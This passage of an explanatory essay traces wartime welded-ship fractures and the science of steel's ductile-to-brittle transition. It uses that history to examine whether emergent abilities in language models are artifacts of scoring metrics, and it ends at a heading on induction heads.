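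In March 1943 another T2, the *Esso Manhattan*, broke in two at the entrance to New York harbour in very moderate seas. The Secretary of the Navy set up a Board of Investigation the next month. Its final report covered 4,694 welded merchant ships, of which 970 had cracked. According to the Board's figures, as cited in *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser's WWII ship quality* (Cushing, 2016), only 25 ships suffered a complete fracture of the main deck or the bottom, eight of these were lost at sea, and structural failures killed 26 people.

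### From the welders to the steel

Morgan Williams was a metallurgist who examined many of the broken plates. He recalls in the National Bureau of Standards' *Mechanical Properties of Metals at Low Temperatures* (1952) that investigators at first blamed welding for all the failures. Few riveted ships had broken so spectacularly. When the investigators couldn't find a bad weld, they blamed the stress left in the metal after a weld cools and shrinks.

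Some of the welding was bad. In one ship, the weld metal had not penetrated the full thickness of a joint beside a hatch. The weld had cracked, and somebody had painted over the crack, leaving red lead paint inside it. The deck broke from that joint after the launch but before the ship was finished. TWI reports that half of the fractures in T2 tankers started in welds that were not at any awkward point in the design.

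Many other fractures started at the square corners of hatches, at openings cut for ladders, or where a stiffening member ended abruptly. Shipbuilders had to weld heavily in these places, so it was easy to blame the weld for a crack that the shape of the structure had caused. The Board eventually concluded that locked-in stresses "do not contribute materially" to the failures.

The failures were puzzling because samples from the broken plates passed the tests that buyers had specified. When Williams's laboratory pulled a smooth bar of this steel until it broke, the bar typically stretched by more than 20 percent and lost about half its cross-section at the break. But along the fractures in the ships, the plates had usually thinned by less than 2 or 3 percent, and the paint beside the break was not cracked.

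A different test reproduced the ships' behaviour. In a Charpy test, a heavy pendulum swings into a small notched bar and breaks it. The height the pendulum reaches afterwards shows how much energy the bar absorbed. Repeating the test at different temperatures shows how the absorbed energy varies with temperature. Williams and his colleagues tested 113 plates from 58 ships and recorded the temperature at which each plate's bars absorbed 15 foot-pounds, or about 20 joules. They sorted the plates by what had happened to them in the ship.

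| What happened in the plate | Number of plates | Average 15 foot-pound temperature |
|---|---|---|
| A fracture started there | 30 | 39 °C |
| A fracture passed through | 45 | 19 °C |
| A fracture ended there, or there was none | 38 | 14 °C |

A plate with a higher temperature in the last column stays brittle in warmer weather. Williams took the plates in the middle row to be ordinary ship steel that happened to lie in a crack's path. The plates in the top row were the worst of an enormous number, since about 5,000 ships each had many places where a crack could start. This explains why most ships survived, and why small random samples from steel mills and shipyards included no plates as bad as the worst in the top row.

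In Britain, the Admiralty's ship welding committee put Constance Tipper, a Cambridge metallurgist, in charge of the same question. Monsalve González, in *Constance Tipper, la mujer que explicó por qué los buques Liberty se fracturaban*, credits her with solving the mystery by examining the steel's structure as well as its chemistry. Steel consists of small crystals called grains, and she showed that a plate with the right ingredients could still be brittle if its grains were too coarse. She should probably share the credit with Williams's team, which found that thick plates were generally more brittle than thin ones and that the difference almost disappeared after allowing for grain size.

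### Two ways for steel to break

Iron crystals under stress can slip or cleave. When they slip, layers of atoms slide over one another, so the metal stretches and absorbs a lot of energy. When they cleave, they split along a flat plane and absorb very little. Steel is ductile when slip relieves the stress before cleavage can begin, and brittle when it doesn't.

Cooling makes slip harder. N. P. Allen of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, writing in the same volume as Williams, reviewed measurements on pure metals at 20 °C and −183 °C. With cooling, the stress at which copper began to deform permanently rose by only about a fifth, but in one sample of iron it rose eightfold. The stress needed for fracture seemed to change much less. If the stress needed for deformation climbs steeply on cooling and the stress needed for fracture stays roughly level, the two must cross at some temperature,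 and around that temperature iron changes from ductile to brittle, a change called the ductile-to-brittle transition.

Allen warned against using the rise in the first quantity to rank different steels. His laboratory had found that adding up to 1 percent manganese to iron made it much more ductile at −196 °C without changing that rise much. The other quantity, the resistance to fracture, must therefore vary between alloys too.

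A notch moves the crossing to a higher temperature. As the metal at the root of the notch stretches, the stiffer metal around it resists its sideways contraction. This puts the metal at the root under tension in several directions at once, so slip needs a higher stress to start. A sudden blow has a similar effect because it leaves less time for slip. A notched plate can therefore snap at a temperature where a slowly stretched smooth bar of the same steel is ductile.

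For a ship to break in two, its steel had to be brittle at the temperature of the sea or air, a notch had to start the crack, and the crack needed a continuous path through the hull. Riveted ships also cracked, but the crack usually stopped at the edge of the first plate. In a welded hull, it could run across the joint into the next plate and continue around the ship.

The *Capitan*, a smaller T1 tanker, broke in two under tow off the American east coast in December 1948. Williams and Meyerson (1949), in *Investigation of Fracture in the T1 Tanker Capitan*, found old, corroded cracks near the edge of the deck, where the side of the ship had evidently bumped against something such as a mooring post. The welded hull had carried these cracks for a considerable time. Then the air temperature fell from about 21 °C to 1 °C in twelve hours while the sea became rough, and one of the old cracks spread.

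Shipbuilders could remove any one of the conditions. They rounded hatch corners and improved the welding. In existing ships, they also cut long slots in the decks and sides and covered them with riveted straps, so that a crack would stop there. Liberty ships of the original all-welded design had 4.18 serious fractures per 100 years of service, while those with the improvements had 0.52. Williams attributes this eightfold reduction largely to the changes in design. The investigators did not yet know how to make tougher steel in the quantities required.

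These repairs are good evidence for the explanation, because stopping a crack at a slot should not help if the hull is simply too weak. But new notches could always form. After the war, another tanker broke almost completely in two while docked for conversion work that was to include fitting crack-stopping straps. The fracture started at marks left by a welder who had attached a small clip to the deck.

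### How long a crack can a plate carry?

Around 1920 the British engineer A. A. Griffith had shown with glass that longer cracks need less stress to spread. In the 1950s George Irwin, at the US Naval Research Laboratory, developed the idea into a method that engineers could use for metals. For a crack through a wide plate, the basic relation is

K = σ√(πa)

Here σ is the stress in the plate away from the crack, a is half the crack's length, and K measures how severely the crack concentrates stress at its tip. The crack runs when K reaches a value called the fracture toughness, which engineers measure by breaking cracked specimens.

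At a stress of 100 MPa, a crack 20 centimetres long (a = 0.1 metres) gives a K of 100 × √0.314, or about 56 MPa√m. Ordinary structural steel has a toughness of perhaps 30 to 50 MPa√m well below its transition temperature and 200 or more well above it. The crack would therefore run through a plate well below that temperature but would not grow in one well above it.

At the *Schenectady*'s deck stress of 68 MPa, a steel with a toughness of 40 MPa√m can contain a crack up to about 22 centimetres long without breaking. With a toughness of 200 MPa√m, the limit is about 5.5 metres. The limit is inversely proportional to the square of the stress, so at a corner that triples the stress, the 22 centimetres shrinks to less than 2.5. A defect of that size could easily be hidden in a bad weld. These figures are rough because the formula assumes that the steel deforms permanently only in a small region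 around the crack tip. The formula fails for short cracks in tough steel, because the whole plate stretches before the crack spreads.

The formula also shows why a small crack that a ship has survived so far can still become dangerous: K rises as the crack grows. The Ship Structure Committee's *Ship Fracture Mechanisms Investigation* (1990) warned that minor fatigue cracks, which lengthen a little with each repeated load, often lead to major fractures if nobody deals with them. It described several recent brittle fractures and cautioned the industry against assuming the problem was in the past.

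Even with the general explanation, researchers struggled for years to reproduce the failures. Fifteen years after the *Schenectady*, Mylonas, Drucker and Brunton (1958), in *Static Brittle-Fracture Initiation at Net Stress 40% of Yield*, called the problem of brittle fracture "far from solved or even clearly understood". Once moving, cracks would run through steel at low stress, but they were hard to start. Sound plates with long, sharp cracks, tested below their transition temperature, generally did not break until the average stress was high enough to deform the whole cross-section, yet several ships had broken at much lower stresses.

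Mylonas and his colleagues suspected that the steel in those ships had been damaged before it broke. They cut notches in plates 10 inches square and squeezed the plates, which used up much of the metal's ability to stretch at the notch roots. They then cooled the plates and slowly pulled on them. One broke at 36 percent of the stress at which the undamaged steel would begin to deform permanently. This was the first time anyone had started such a low-stress fracture under controlled conditions in steel plate without welds. The result fits the *Capitan*, whose fracture started in metal that an earlier bump had bent.

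### What people knew before the war

Engineers had known for half a century that a notch could make some steels break instead of bend. *The History and Importance of Impact Testing* (Siewert, Manahan and colleagues, 2000) traces this knowledge to 1892, when a French researcher, Le Chatelier, dropped weights on notched bars and found that some steels broke even though smooth bars of the same steel bent. An American engineer named Russell described a pendulum machine for impact testing a few years later, and by 1902 a bibliography of the field listed more than 100 papers. At a conference in 1912, a steel producer's testimonial credited improved impact tests with a twentyfold reduction in the number of parts rejected as brittle.

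More recent warnings also existed. In the mid-1930s the National Bureau of Standards investigated a broken aircraft part and showed that a notched plate of a normally ductile metal could fail in a brittle way. In 1938 a welded road bridge at Hasselt in Belgium collapsed through brittle fracture.

Yet buyers of steel rarely asked for an impact test. They specified strength and how much a smooth bar should stretch, and the plates met those requirements. In its letter introducing the *Capitan* report, the Ship Structure Committee wrote that sensitivity to notches was not recognised as important to the quality of steel when the ship's steel was bought. It added that the crew could have done nothing to foresee or prevent the break.

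One reason for the neglect was that engineers doubted the test. Siewert and colleagues describe long arguments over whether impact tests could ever be reproducible enough to serve as a standard. The American testing society ASTM published a method in 1933 but marked it "tentative". The doubts were reasonable. When a US Army arsenal first checked industrial machines against its own in the 1950s, only one came within the proposed limit for specimens that absorb little energy, though most passed after maintenance.

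A second reason was that this quality of steel had worked in riveted ships. Riveting didn't make the steel tougher, but it limited the damage by stopping cracks at the plate edges. Shipbuilders were relying on years of service that didn't show how the same steel would behave in a continuous hull. Anyone who combined the notch tests with the change to welding could have known that a brittle fracture might now cross a whole ship, but I have found no record that anyone did so in time.

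Better steel was also available. A Charpy test measures the energy needed to break a bar one centimetre across. Kiel University's *The Liberty Ships* reproduces Charpy results in which plate from Liberty ships performs worse than a ship plate from 1920 and varies more from sample to sample. But nobody could yet have set a sensible minimum for ship plate, because relating the energy that breaks a small bar to the behaviour of a hull required tests on plates from broken ships.

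### One steel, several transition temperatures

Steel changes from ductile to brittle over a range of temperatures, so engineers have to choose a point in that range to call the transition temperature. They can choose the temperature at which a test bar absorbs 15 foot-pounds of energy, the one at which it absorbs half the maximum energy, or the one at which brittle patches first appear on the broken surface.

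Suppose bars of a hypothetical steel absorb about 5 joules when very cold and 100 when warm, with a smooth S-shaped rise centred on 20 °C. If the rise has a typical width, the bars might absorb 20 joules at −1 °C and 50 joules at 19 °C. An engineer who defines the transition as the point where bars absorb 20 joules would place it just below freezing, while one who uses 50 joules would place it at room temperature, from the same data. The choice of score can similarly move a language model's apparent threshold.

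According to Williams, different criteria usually rank a group of steels in roughly the same order. But carbon changes the shape of the energy curve as well as its position, so its effect depends on the criterion. The tests also mix resistance to starting a crack with resistance to its spread, and in 1951 specialists were still debating which mattered more for ships.

Williams also fitted a formula for the highest 15 foot-pound temperature to expect from a plate's composition. In degrees Fahrenheit, it is

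100 + 300C + 1000P − 100Mn − 300Si − 5G

The chemical symbols stand for the percentages of carbon, phosphorus, manganese and silicon, and G is a number that increases as the grains get finer. The formula held for 95 percent of the ship plates. Silicon lowered the transition temperature in the small amounts found in those plates, but researchers at the Naval Research Laboratory found that larger amounts raised it again. Williams called the disagreement an illustration of "the dangers of optimistic extrapolation" and set limits on the compositions the formula applies to.

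The 15 foot-pound rule had the same weakness. By the early 1950s, engineers were using it as a reference because it seemed to mark the highest temperature at which a brittle fracture would start in ship steel. Steelmakers then changed the alloying elements, refined the grains and introduced new heat treatments. TWI reports that brittle fractures could start in these newer steels at temperatures where the Charpy energy was above 15 foot-pounds. A plate could therefore pass the old test and still be unsafe. The physics of cleavage had not changed, but the threshold was based on older steels and did not hold for the newer ones.

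### The Master Curve

Engineers now have a better way to describe the transition. The Finnish researcher Kim Wallin developed the Master Curve, which ASTM adopted in 1997 as standard E1921. It predicts fracture toughness itself, for the family of steels to which ordinary structural steel belongs. For specimens 25 millimetres thick, the median toughness in MPa√m at temperature T is

30 + 70 × exp[0.019(T − T₀)]

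T₀ is the temperature, in degrees Celsius, at which the median is 100. The curve has the same shape for every steel in the family, and only T₀ differs. An engineer can therefore predict how quickly an untested steel's toughness will rise with temperature, but has to break several specimens to learn at what temperatures the rise will occur.

The standard also describes how much specimens vary. Besides the median, the table gives the values that 5 percent and 95 percent of specimens fall below.

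| Temperature | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 °C below T₀ | 39 | 57 | 73 |
| T₀ | 62 | 100 | 135 |
| 50 °C above T₀ | 120 | 211 | 295 |

The specimens behind each row are nominally identical in steel, dimensions and test temperature. Even so, at T₀ the toughest twentieth are more than twice as tough as the weakest twentieth. This spread resembles the variation among training runs that differ only in their seed.

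The scatter arises because cleavage starts at a single point. Steel contains tiny hard particles, and fracture begins when one near the crack tip breaks and the split spreads into the surrounding metal. The whole specimen fails when its weakest point does, so its toughness depends on whether a particle that can start a fracture lies close to the tip. Particle positions differ between pieces of the same plate, so their toughness differs too.

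This picture also gives the form of the scatter. The highly stressed region at the crack tip grows in proportion to K² in both height and length, so its area grows as K⁴. Its volume is that area times the thickness of the specimen. The more metal there is under high stress, the likelier it is to contain a particle that will start a fracture. At T₀, for a specimen B millimetres thick, the probability that it has broken by the time the load reaches K is about

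1 − exp{ −(B/25) × [(K − 20)/88]⁴ }

The 20 is a minimum toughness, below which the model assumes cleavage can't occur. Thicker specimens are less tough on average because the crack front passes more particles. The median at T₀ is about 121 MPa√m for a specimen 10 millimetres thick, 100 for 25 millimetres, and 77 for 100 millimetres. Applying results from small bars directly to a thick plate will overestimate its toughness.

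For the earlier crack, 20 centimetres long under a stress of 100 MPa, in a plate 25 millimetres thick, the same calculation gives a chance of running of about 46 percent at 50 °C below T₀, 3 percent at T₀, and less than 0.1 percent at 50 °C above it. Better measurements of T₀ would make these odds more reliable, but we still couldn't predict which of two identical plates would break.

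## Do sudden jumps in language models come from the way they are scored?

Steel breaks differently in the cold, whichever criterion engineers use to define its transition temperature. With language models, it is less clear that anything but the score changes. When a larger model passes a test that a smaller one failed, the larger model may be doing something new, or the test may have given the smaller model no credit for coming close.

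### The evidence of 2022

The case for emergent abilities rested on a set of similar-looking graphs. Alongside the short sums on which GPT-3 suddenly improved, Wei and colleagues plotted scores on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects such as history and law. Models in the GPT-3, Chinchilla and Gopher families (the last also from DeepMind) did no better than guessing when trained with around 10^22 operations or fewer. At 3 to 5 × 10^23 operations, models in all three families scored well above chance. Few models lay between these levels, and Gopher's largest model at chance had 7.1 billion parameters while the next largest had 280 billion.

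Another graph showed results on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one worked example, the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models scored no better than chance. GPT-3's developers sensibly suspected its design, which processes text in one direction only, and suggested training a model of similar size that processes it in both. More scale turned out to be enough, as PaLM later beat chance without that change, at 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10^24 operations.

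Two of the authors also sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand, according to whether scores rose steadily, stayed flat or jumped at some model size. They expected arithmetic to account for many of the sudden jumps, as it had for some of the first ones found, but its share was fairly low. Tasks involving analogies had one of the highest shares. No kind of task stood out clearly enough to suggest a cause.

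Wei and colleagues wrote that scoring long answers by exact match "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". They thought this could be only part of the explanation, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests, which don't require long answers. A year later, three Stanford researchers argued that scoring could account for the jumps on both kinds of test.

### How steady progress can look sudden

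In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo start from the smooth fall in loss as models grow. For illustration, they let the loss on each token follow a power law in the number of parameters N:

loss per token = (N/c)^α, with α negative

Because loss is a negative logarithm, the probability of getting one token right is

p = e^(−loss)

This also rises smoothly. Now suppose that a task has an answer L tokens long, and that the metric is exact match. If each token is right or wrong independently of the others, the model gets the whole answer right with probability

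accuracy ≈ p^L = e^(−L × loss)

| Chance of getting each token right | Accuracy, 1 token | Accuracy, 5 tokens | Accuracy, 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.006 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

A model that gets 60 percent of tokens right almost never gets a ten-token answer entirely right, while one that gets 95 percent right does so more than half the time. On one-token answers, the same two models score 60 and 95 percent, a difference that would not be considered emergent.

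A graph can show this for a hypothetical family of models whose loss on these tokens halves every time the number of parameters quadruples. The answers are again ten tokens long.

| Parameters | Loss per token | Chance of getting each token right | Average wrong tokens per answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.80 | 0.45 | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 4 billion | 0.40 | 0.67 | 3.3 | 2% |
| 16 billion | 0.20 | 0.82 | 1.8 | 14% |
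| 64 billion | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 37% |
| 256 billion | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 61% |

The number of wrong tokens was already falling across the two smallest models, though someone who had tested only those two would conclude that this family can't do the task. Nothing special happens to the models between 4 and 16 billion parameters. Accuracy rises over a 256-fold increase in size, so the rise looks abrupt only when a family has just two or three models in that range.

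The formula also gives the point where accuracy rises. Accuracy reaches one half when the loss per token falls to 0.69/L, which is 0.69 for a one-token answer and 0.069 for a ten-token answer. In the imaginary family, the longer answer therefore needs a model 100 times larger. The real GPT-3 models at least fit the pattern of longer answers needing larger models. Wei and colleagues judged that three-digit addition and subtraction emerged at 13 billion parameters and the four- and five-digit versions at 175 billion.

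Multiple-choice questions need a separate argument, because the model only has to pick one option. The usual metric gives one point if the right option has the highest probability and zero otherwise. On a question with two options, a model that raises the probability of the right one from 0.49 to 0.51 goes from zero to one point. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the right one, only falls from 0.26 to 0.24.

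This explanation works for one question, but a benchmark score is an average over many. If models start answering different questions correctly at different sizes, the average rises gradually, even though the change on each question is abrupt. For scores on MMLU to improve suddenly, models must start answering a large share of its 14,042 questions correctly at about the same size, and the metric can't explain why they would.

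### Rare successes and short tests

A model with 0.6 percent accuracy has a 55 percent chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test, which would give it the same score as a model with no ability at all. On 1,000 questions, it would average six right answers and would almost always get at least one.

Schaeffer and colleagues call this a limit on resolution, the smallest difference a test can measure. With one attempt per question, the resolution is one divided by the number of questions. One of the BIG-Bench tasks in Wei and colleagues' analysis had only 32 questions, so scores moved in steps of about 3 percentage points. Exact-match scoring makes the problem worse because a model with middling accuracy on single tokens has very low accuracy on whole answers, and it takes many questions to distinguish that accuracy from zero.

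Researchers can also improve the resolution by asking the same questions many times. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had models answer each question repeatedly until they got it right, up to about 100,000 times. If a model first succeeds on its 20,000th attempt, its estimated success rate is 1 in 20,000. They trained models of 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and tested them on writing code and on BIG-Bench tasks such as naming a film from a string of emojis. To keep lucky guesses from counting as skill, they removed films whose titles are common words, such as "It".

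Success rates of around 1 in 100,000 rose steadily with model size on tasks where an ordinary test would have shown only zeros. The method can't detect such small improvements on multiple-choice questions, because lucky guesses would hide them.

### Testing the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the formula's predictions on GPT-3 models by having them multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. They scored the same outputs in two ways. By exact match, accuracy rose sharply with model size when the answer had four or five digits. They also measured token edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to correct the answer. This distance should be roughly L × (1 − p) and so improve in step with p, and it did improve smoothly. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance under exact match.

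Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts. This is perhaps the best evidence for the argument, because the result could easily have been different. The smoothness of the edit-distance curve is less convincing because only four GPT-3 models were available, with 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. The largest is 26 times the size of the next largest, so the data can't rule out a sharp change between them.

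Next, the team looked at which metrics produce jumps. BIG-Bench's tasks use 39 preferred metrics, and the jumps in a list that Wei had compiled by hand appeared under only four. Two of these, exact match and the multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92 percent of the cases. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how many tasks use those two metrics, since it would be unremarkable if nearly all of them did. The team answers that BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, so jumps could have appeared under other metrics too.

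Some jumps may also be flukes. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which makes some 88,000 curves. Researchers who search that many for a sudden rise will find a few by luck.

The last test instead tried to create jumps. Nobody had reported emergent abilities in image models, so the team trained several kinds and changed the scoring. One kind compressed and reconstructed small photographs, and its average error fell smoothly as the models grew. When the team instead counted the photographs with an error below a fixed cutoff, the score rose sharply at a certain size. Models that recognised handwritten characters improved smoothly when scored on single characters, but abruptly when they had to get a whole set right to score.

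These experiments show that a metric can make smooth progress look like a sudden jump, but they can't show that this happened in any particular language model.

### When errors come together

The formula p^L assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every token. Schaeffer and colleagues say that neither assumption is true, the first in a footnote and the second in an appendix. They defend the formula as an approximation that gives curves of the right shape.

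How much this matters depends on how the errors cluster. Suppose a model gets 60 percent of the digits right in ten-digit sums. If its errors are independent, it gets 0.6 percent of the sums right. But if it has learned a method that works on some sums and fails completely on others, it could get every digit right in 60 percent of the sums and every digit wrong in the rest. Its accuracy would then be a hundred times as high, with the same share of correct digits.

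When errors cluster like this, exact-match scoring distorts progress less, because accuracy stays close to p. A sudden rise in accuracy would then require a sudden rise in p. So the argument is strongest for models that make scattered errors, and weaker for models that either know a method or don't.

A smooth metric can also hide a real jump when some digits of an answer are harder to get right than others. In long multiplication, the last digit of the answer depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, whereas a middle digit depends on several products and carries. Suppose a model almost always gets four digits of a five-digit answer right, and its success on the hard middle digit rises from 10 to 90 percent between one model size and the next. Exact-match accuracy would show the jump, but the average edit distance would fall by only 0.8 out of a possible 5, which could pass for gradual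 progress.

### Does partial credit remove the jump?

In a blog post on common objections to emergence, Wei replied to this argument partly by saying that exact match is often what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, and has no use for 37 even though it is closer than most wrong answers. Wei is right about what matters to users. A company deciding whether to rely on a model for bookkeeping should care whether whole answers are correct, and so should anyone worried about a model writing working malicious software. But this doesn't answer the claim about what causes the jumps, since a jump can matter a great deal and still come from smooth improvement in single tokens.

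His other replies do concern the cause. Critics had said that jumps look sharp because graphs plot model size on a logarithmic axis. He redrew the arithmetic graph on a linear axis, and the rise between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still there. He also pointed to three BIG-Bench tasks in which models wrote out their answers. Scores on these tasks jumped at the same model size even under metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE.

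That second piece of evidence is weaker than it looks, because a metric can give partial credit and still exaggerate progress. BLEU counts how many sequences of one, two, three and four words the answer shares with a reference answer, then multiplies the four results and takes a root. An answer with no matching four-word sequence scores zero, no matter how many single words are right. In simulations by Schaeffer's team, small changes in the error rate caused sharp changes in both BLEU and a version of ROUGE.

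The loss curves are harder to explain by the choice of metric. Wei and colleagues measured the loss on the right answers for six BIG-Bench tasks, using the LaMDA models. On all six, the loss improved at model sizes where the ordinary score was flat, much as the metric argument would predict. But on the three tasks with written answers, the loss curve also bent where the score rose sharply, even though loss is a very smooth metric. Wei describes a large kink on one of these tasks, which involved converting between phonetic symbols and ordinary spelling.

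On the three multiple-choice tasks, the smooth improvement before the jump in accuracy was not obviously progress on the tasks themselves. The probabilities of the right and wrong answers both changed steadily with model size, and they separated only at the size where accuracy rose. Small models were presumably learning what answers to such questions tend to look like, which raises or lowers the probability of every option together and doesn't help in choosing between them.

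In some examples Wei gives, performance falls over several model sizes and then climbs steeply. The formula p^L can't produce this pattern from steady improvement, because accuracy never falls while p is rising.

### Thresholds under continuous scores

The most direct challenge came from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), in which Du, Zeng and colleagues plotted scores against loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The three main ones had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and were each trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. The researchers tested checkpoints from these runs on 12 benchmarks.

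Models of different sizes fell on the same curve when their scores were plotted against loss. At a given loss, a small model trained for a long time did about as well as a large one trained briefly. When the same scores were plotted against training compute, the curves for different sizes separated on most tasks. Loss therefore behaves as one would hope a control variable would, much as the Mach number does for drag at different altitudes. But loss only summarizes how well training has gone and doesn't identify a mechanism.

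On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, then began to climb. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, and its Chinese translation. RACE, a reading test, was among the eight, although it also consists of multiple-choice exam questions scored by accuracy. If the metric alone caused the flat stretch, RACE should have had one too. Du and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks differ because some have harder questions.

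They then rescored the two multiple-choice exams with continuous metrics. The probability the models assigned to the right option stayed at chance until the loss reached the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but Du and colleagues explain that it can improve without a model learning anything about the questions. For a question with four options, the full Brier score adds up the squared errors on all four, so lower is better. A model that always puts all its confidence in option A averages 1.5, while one that gives every option a probability of a quarter gets 0.75. Only a score below 0.75 shows any knowledge of the answers.

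Schaeffer's team had used the Brier score to make LaMDA's jumps disappear on four BIG-Bench tasks. Du and colleagues calculated what guessing would score on each task and found that only the largest LaMDA model did better. The smooth improvement among the smaller models may therefore have been only a shift from confident guessing to cautious guessing. The calculation depends on an assumption about how the original scores were scaled, but without that assumption, one of the scores for the smallest model would be implausibly good.

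Du and colleagues found a threshold more than a jump. Scores climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2, so the curve changed slope at that point. In the terms used in 2022, their results support the claim that an ability can be wholly absent up to some point, but give less support to the claim that it then arrives all at once. The 2.2 figure also depends on their data and how they split text into tokens, so it may not hold for models made differently, just as the 15 foot-pound rule for ship steel may not hold for steel made differently.

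Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, avoided the Brier score's problem by using only the share of probability on the correct option. They tested 56 language models. On questions in Persian, one of Wei and colleagues' original examples, the jump became a smooth rise, as the metric argument predicts. On MMLU and a multiple-choice arithmetic test, the score still rose sharply after a long flat stretch. The models came from many developers, so differences in training may have caused some of the unevenness.

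They also explain the flat stretch. They grouped the questions by difficulty and found that performance on the hard ones got worse with scale before it got better. On the easy ones it improved, slipped back and improved again. The average hardly moved while the two trends offset each other, then rose sharply once both were rising. One hard question is about where heat "doesn't flow from" under the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models gave the right option, "cold to hot without external energy", an average probability of 0.18, which is worse than guessing. They gave a higher probability to the option that would be right without the word "doesn't".

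Part of this pattern may come from how the questions were sorted. Wu and Lo defined a hard question as one on which models below the threshold did badly. If the smallest models are close to guessing on every question, questions chosen for low average scores must be ones on which somewhat larger models did worse. But the sorting can't explain the later recovery, and the heat question is a plausible example of how a little understanding can lower a model's score.

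Hu and colleagues found a different departure from the simple formula. Suppose a task has several steps, and the negative logarithm of each step's success rate falls as a power of model size. Adding these values gives the negative logarithm of the success rate for the whole task. Plotted against model size on logarithmic axes, this total forms a straight line if there is one step. If there are several steps with different exponents, it forms a curve that flattens, because the slowest-improving step comes to dominate. On some tasks, Hu and colleagues saw the curve steepen instead, meaning that performance rose smoothly but faster than compounding errors can explain. They suggest that different mechanisms inside the model take over from one another as it grows.

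Reviews written in 2026 differ in emphasis. van Duijn and colleagues call the suddenness of emergent abilities contested and set out the metric argument against it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, citing sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on single examples and inside models during training. Tung-Yu Wu is a leading author of both that review and the study of 56 models, so the two are not fully independent. Still, the review's conclusion fits the evidence, which supports a scoring effect well for GPT-3's sums and the Persian questions but poorly for MMLU. Schaeffer's team would not necessarily disagree, since their paper says that language models may have some real emergent abilities.

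For many of the original 137 examples on Wei's list, nobody knows whether the jump came from the scoring or from the model itself, and chance variation from the random seed may have made some of the jumps sharper.

### Explaining a score and forecasting it

When the metric argument applies, it explains the jump well in hindsight. It identifies the variable that matters, the loss on the answer's tokens, and shows why exact-match accuracy rises where it does. The same gradual process continues throughout, so there is no change of regime to explain. A sudden jump in a score is therefore not enough to show that the model itself changed suddenly.

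Schaeffer drew a stronger conclusion in Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), saying of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". This doesn't follow. Forecasting exact-match accuracy requires measuring p in small models on the task in question, extrapolating it to a larger model, and then converting it into accuracy. Each step can go wrong, and the conversion magnifies any error from the first two.

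Suppose a forecaster predicts that the next model will get 95 percent of tokens right, and it gets 97 percent. For a ten-token answer, the predicted accuracy is 60 percent and the actual accuracy is 74 percent. For a 100-token answer, the prediction is 0.6 percent and the actual figure is nearly 5 percent. If the model reaches 99 percent per token, its accuracy on the long answer is 37 percent. The formula can explain a jump afterwards as the result of gradual improvement, but it also makes the jump's timing hard to predict, especially for longer tasks, because small errors in the per-token forecast compound. Correlated errors make prediction harder still, since the forecaster would also need to know how the next model's mistakes will cluster.

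The forecaster also has to choose the right smooth measure before the jump. Schaeffer's team picked edit distance for tasks they already knew large models could do. For a task that no model can yet do, a falling loss may mean that the ability is developing, or only that the models are learning what an answer looks like. Wei and colleagues found that loss improved long before the scores did, but reported that they couldn't use the loss to predict the model size at which the scores would rise.

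Better measurements can make forecasts more accurate. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave small models varying amounts of help with GSM8K problems so that the models would score above zero. They used the results to forecast a much larger model's unaided score to within 3 percentage points, while an ordinary fit to the same small models missed by 13.

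## What changes inside a model when an ability appears?

Engineers at Langley had years of lift and drag figures before they photographed the air and saw the shock wave. Like a drag figure, a benchmark score measures a result without showing what happened inside the model to produce it. But researchers have an advantage over the engineers, because they can read and change any number in a language model and run it again. For a few simple abilities, they have found parts of the model that change when the ability appears.

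Most of this work concerns attention heads. Language models are usually transformers, which process text in a stack of layers, and each layer contains several heads. The heads carry information from one token's position to another. At each token, a head computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with another list, called a key, for every token up to that point. A closer match gives a higher score s, and the head converts the scores into weights:

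weight on token j = e^(s_j) / (sum of e^s over all the candidate tokens)

The weights add up to 1. The head then takes a third list from each token, its value, and passes on the weighted average of these values. A head that spreads its weight evenly over 100 tokens passes on an equal mix of their values, while one that puts 95 percent on a single token mostly copies information from that token. The table of all the head's weights on a piece of text is called its attention pattern.

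### Induction heads

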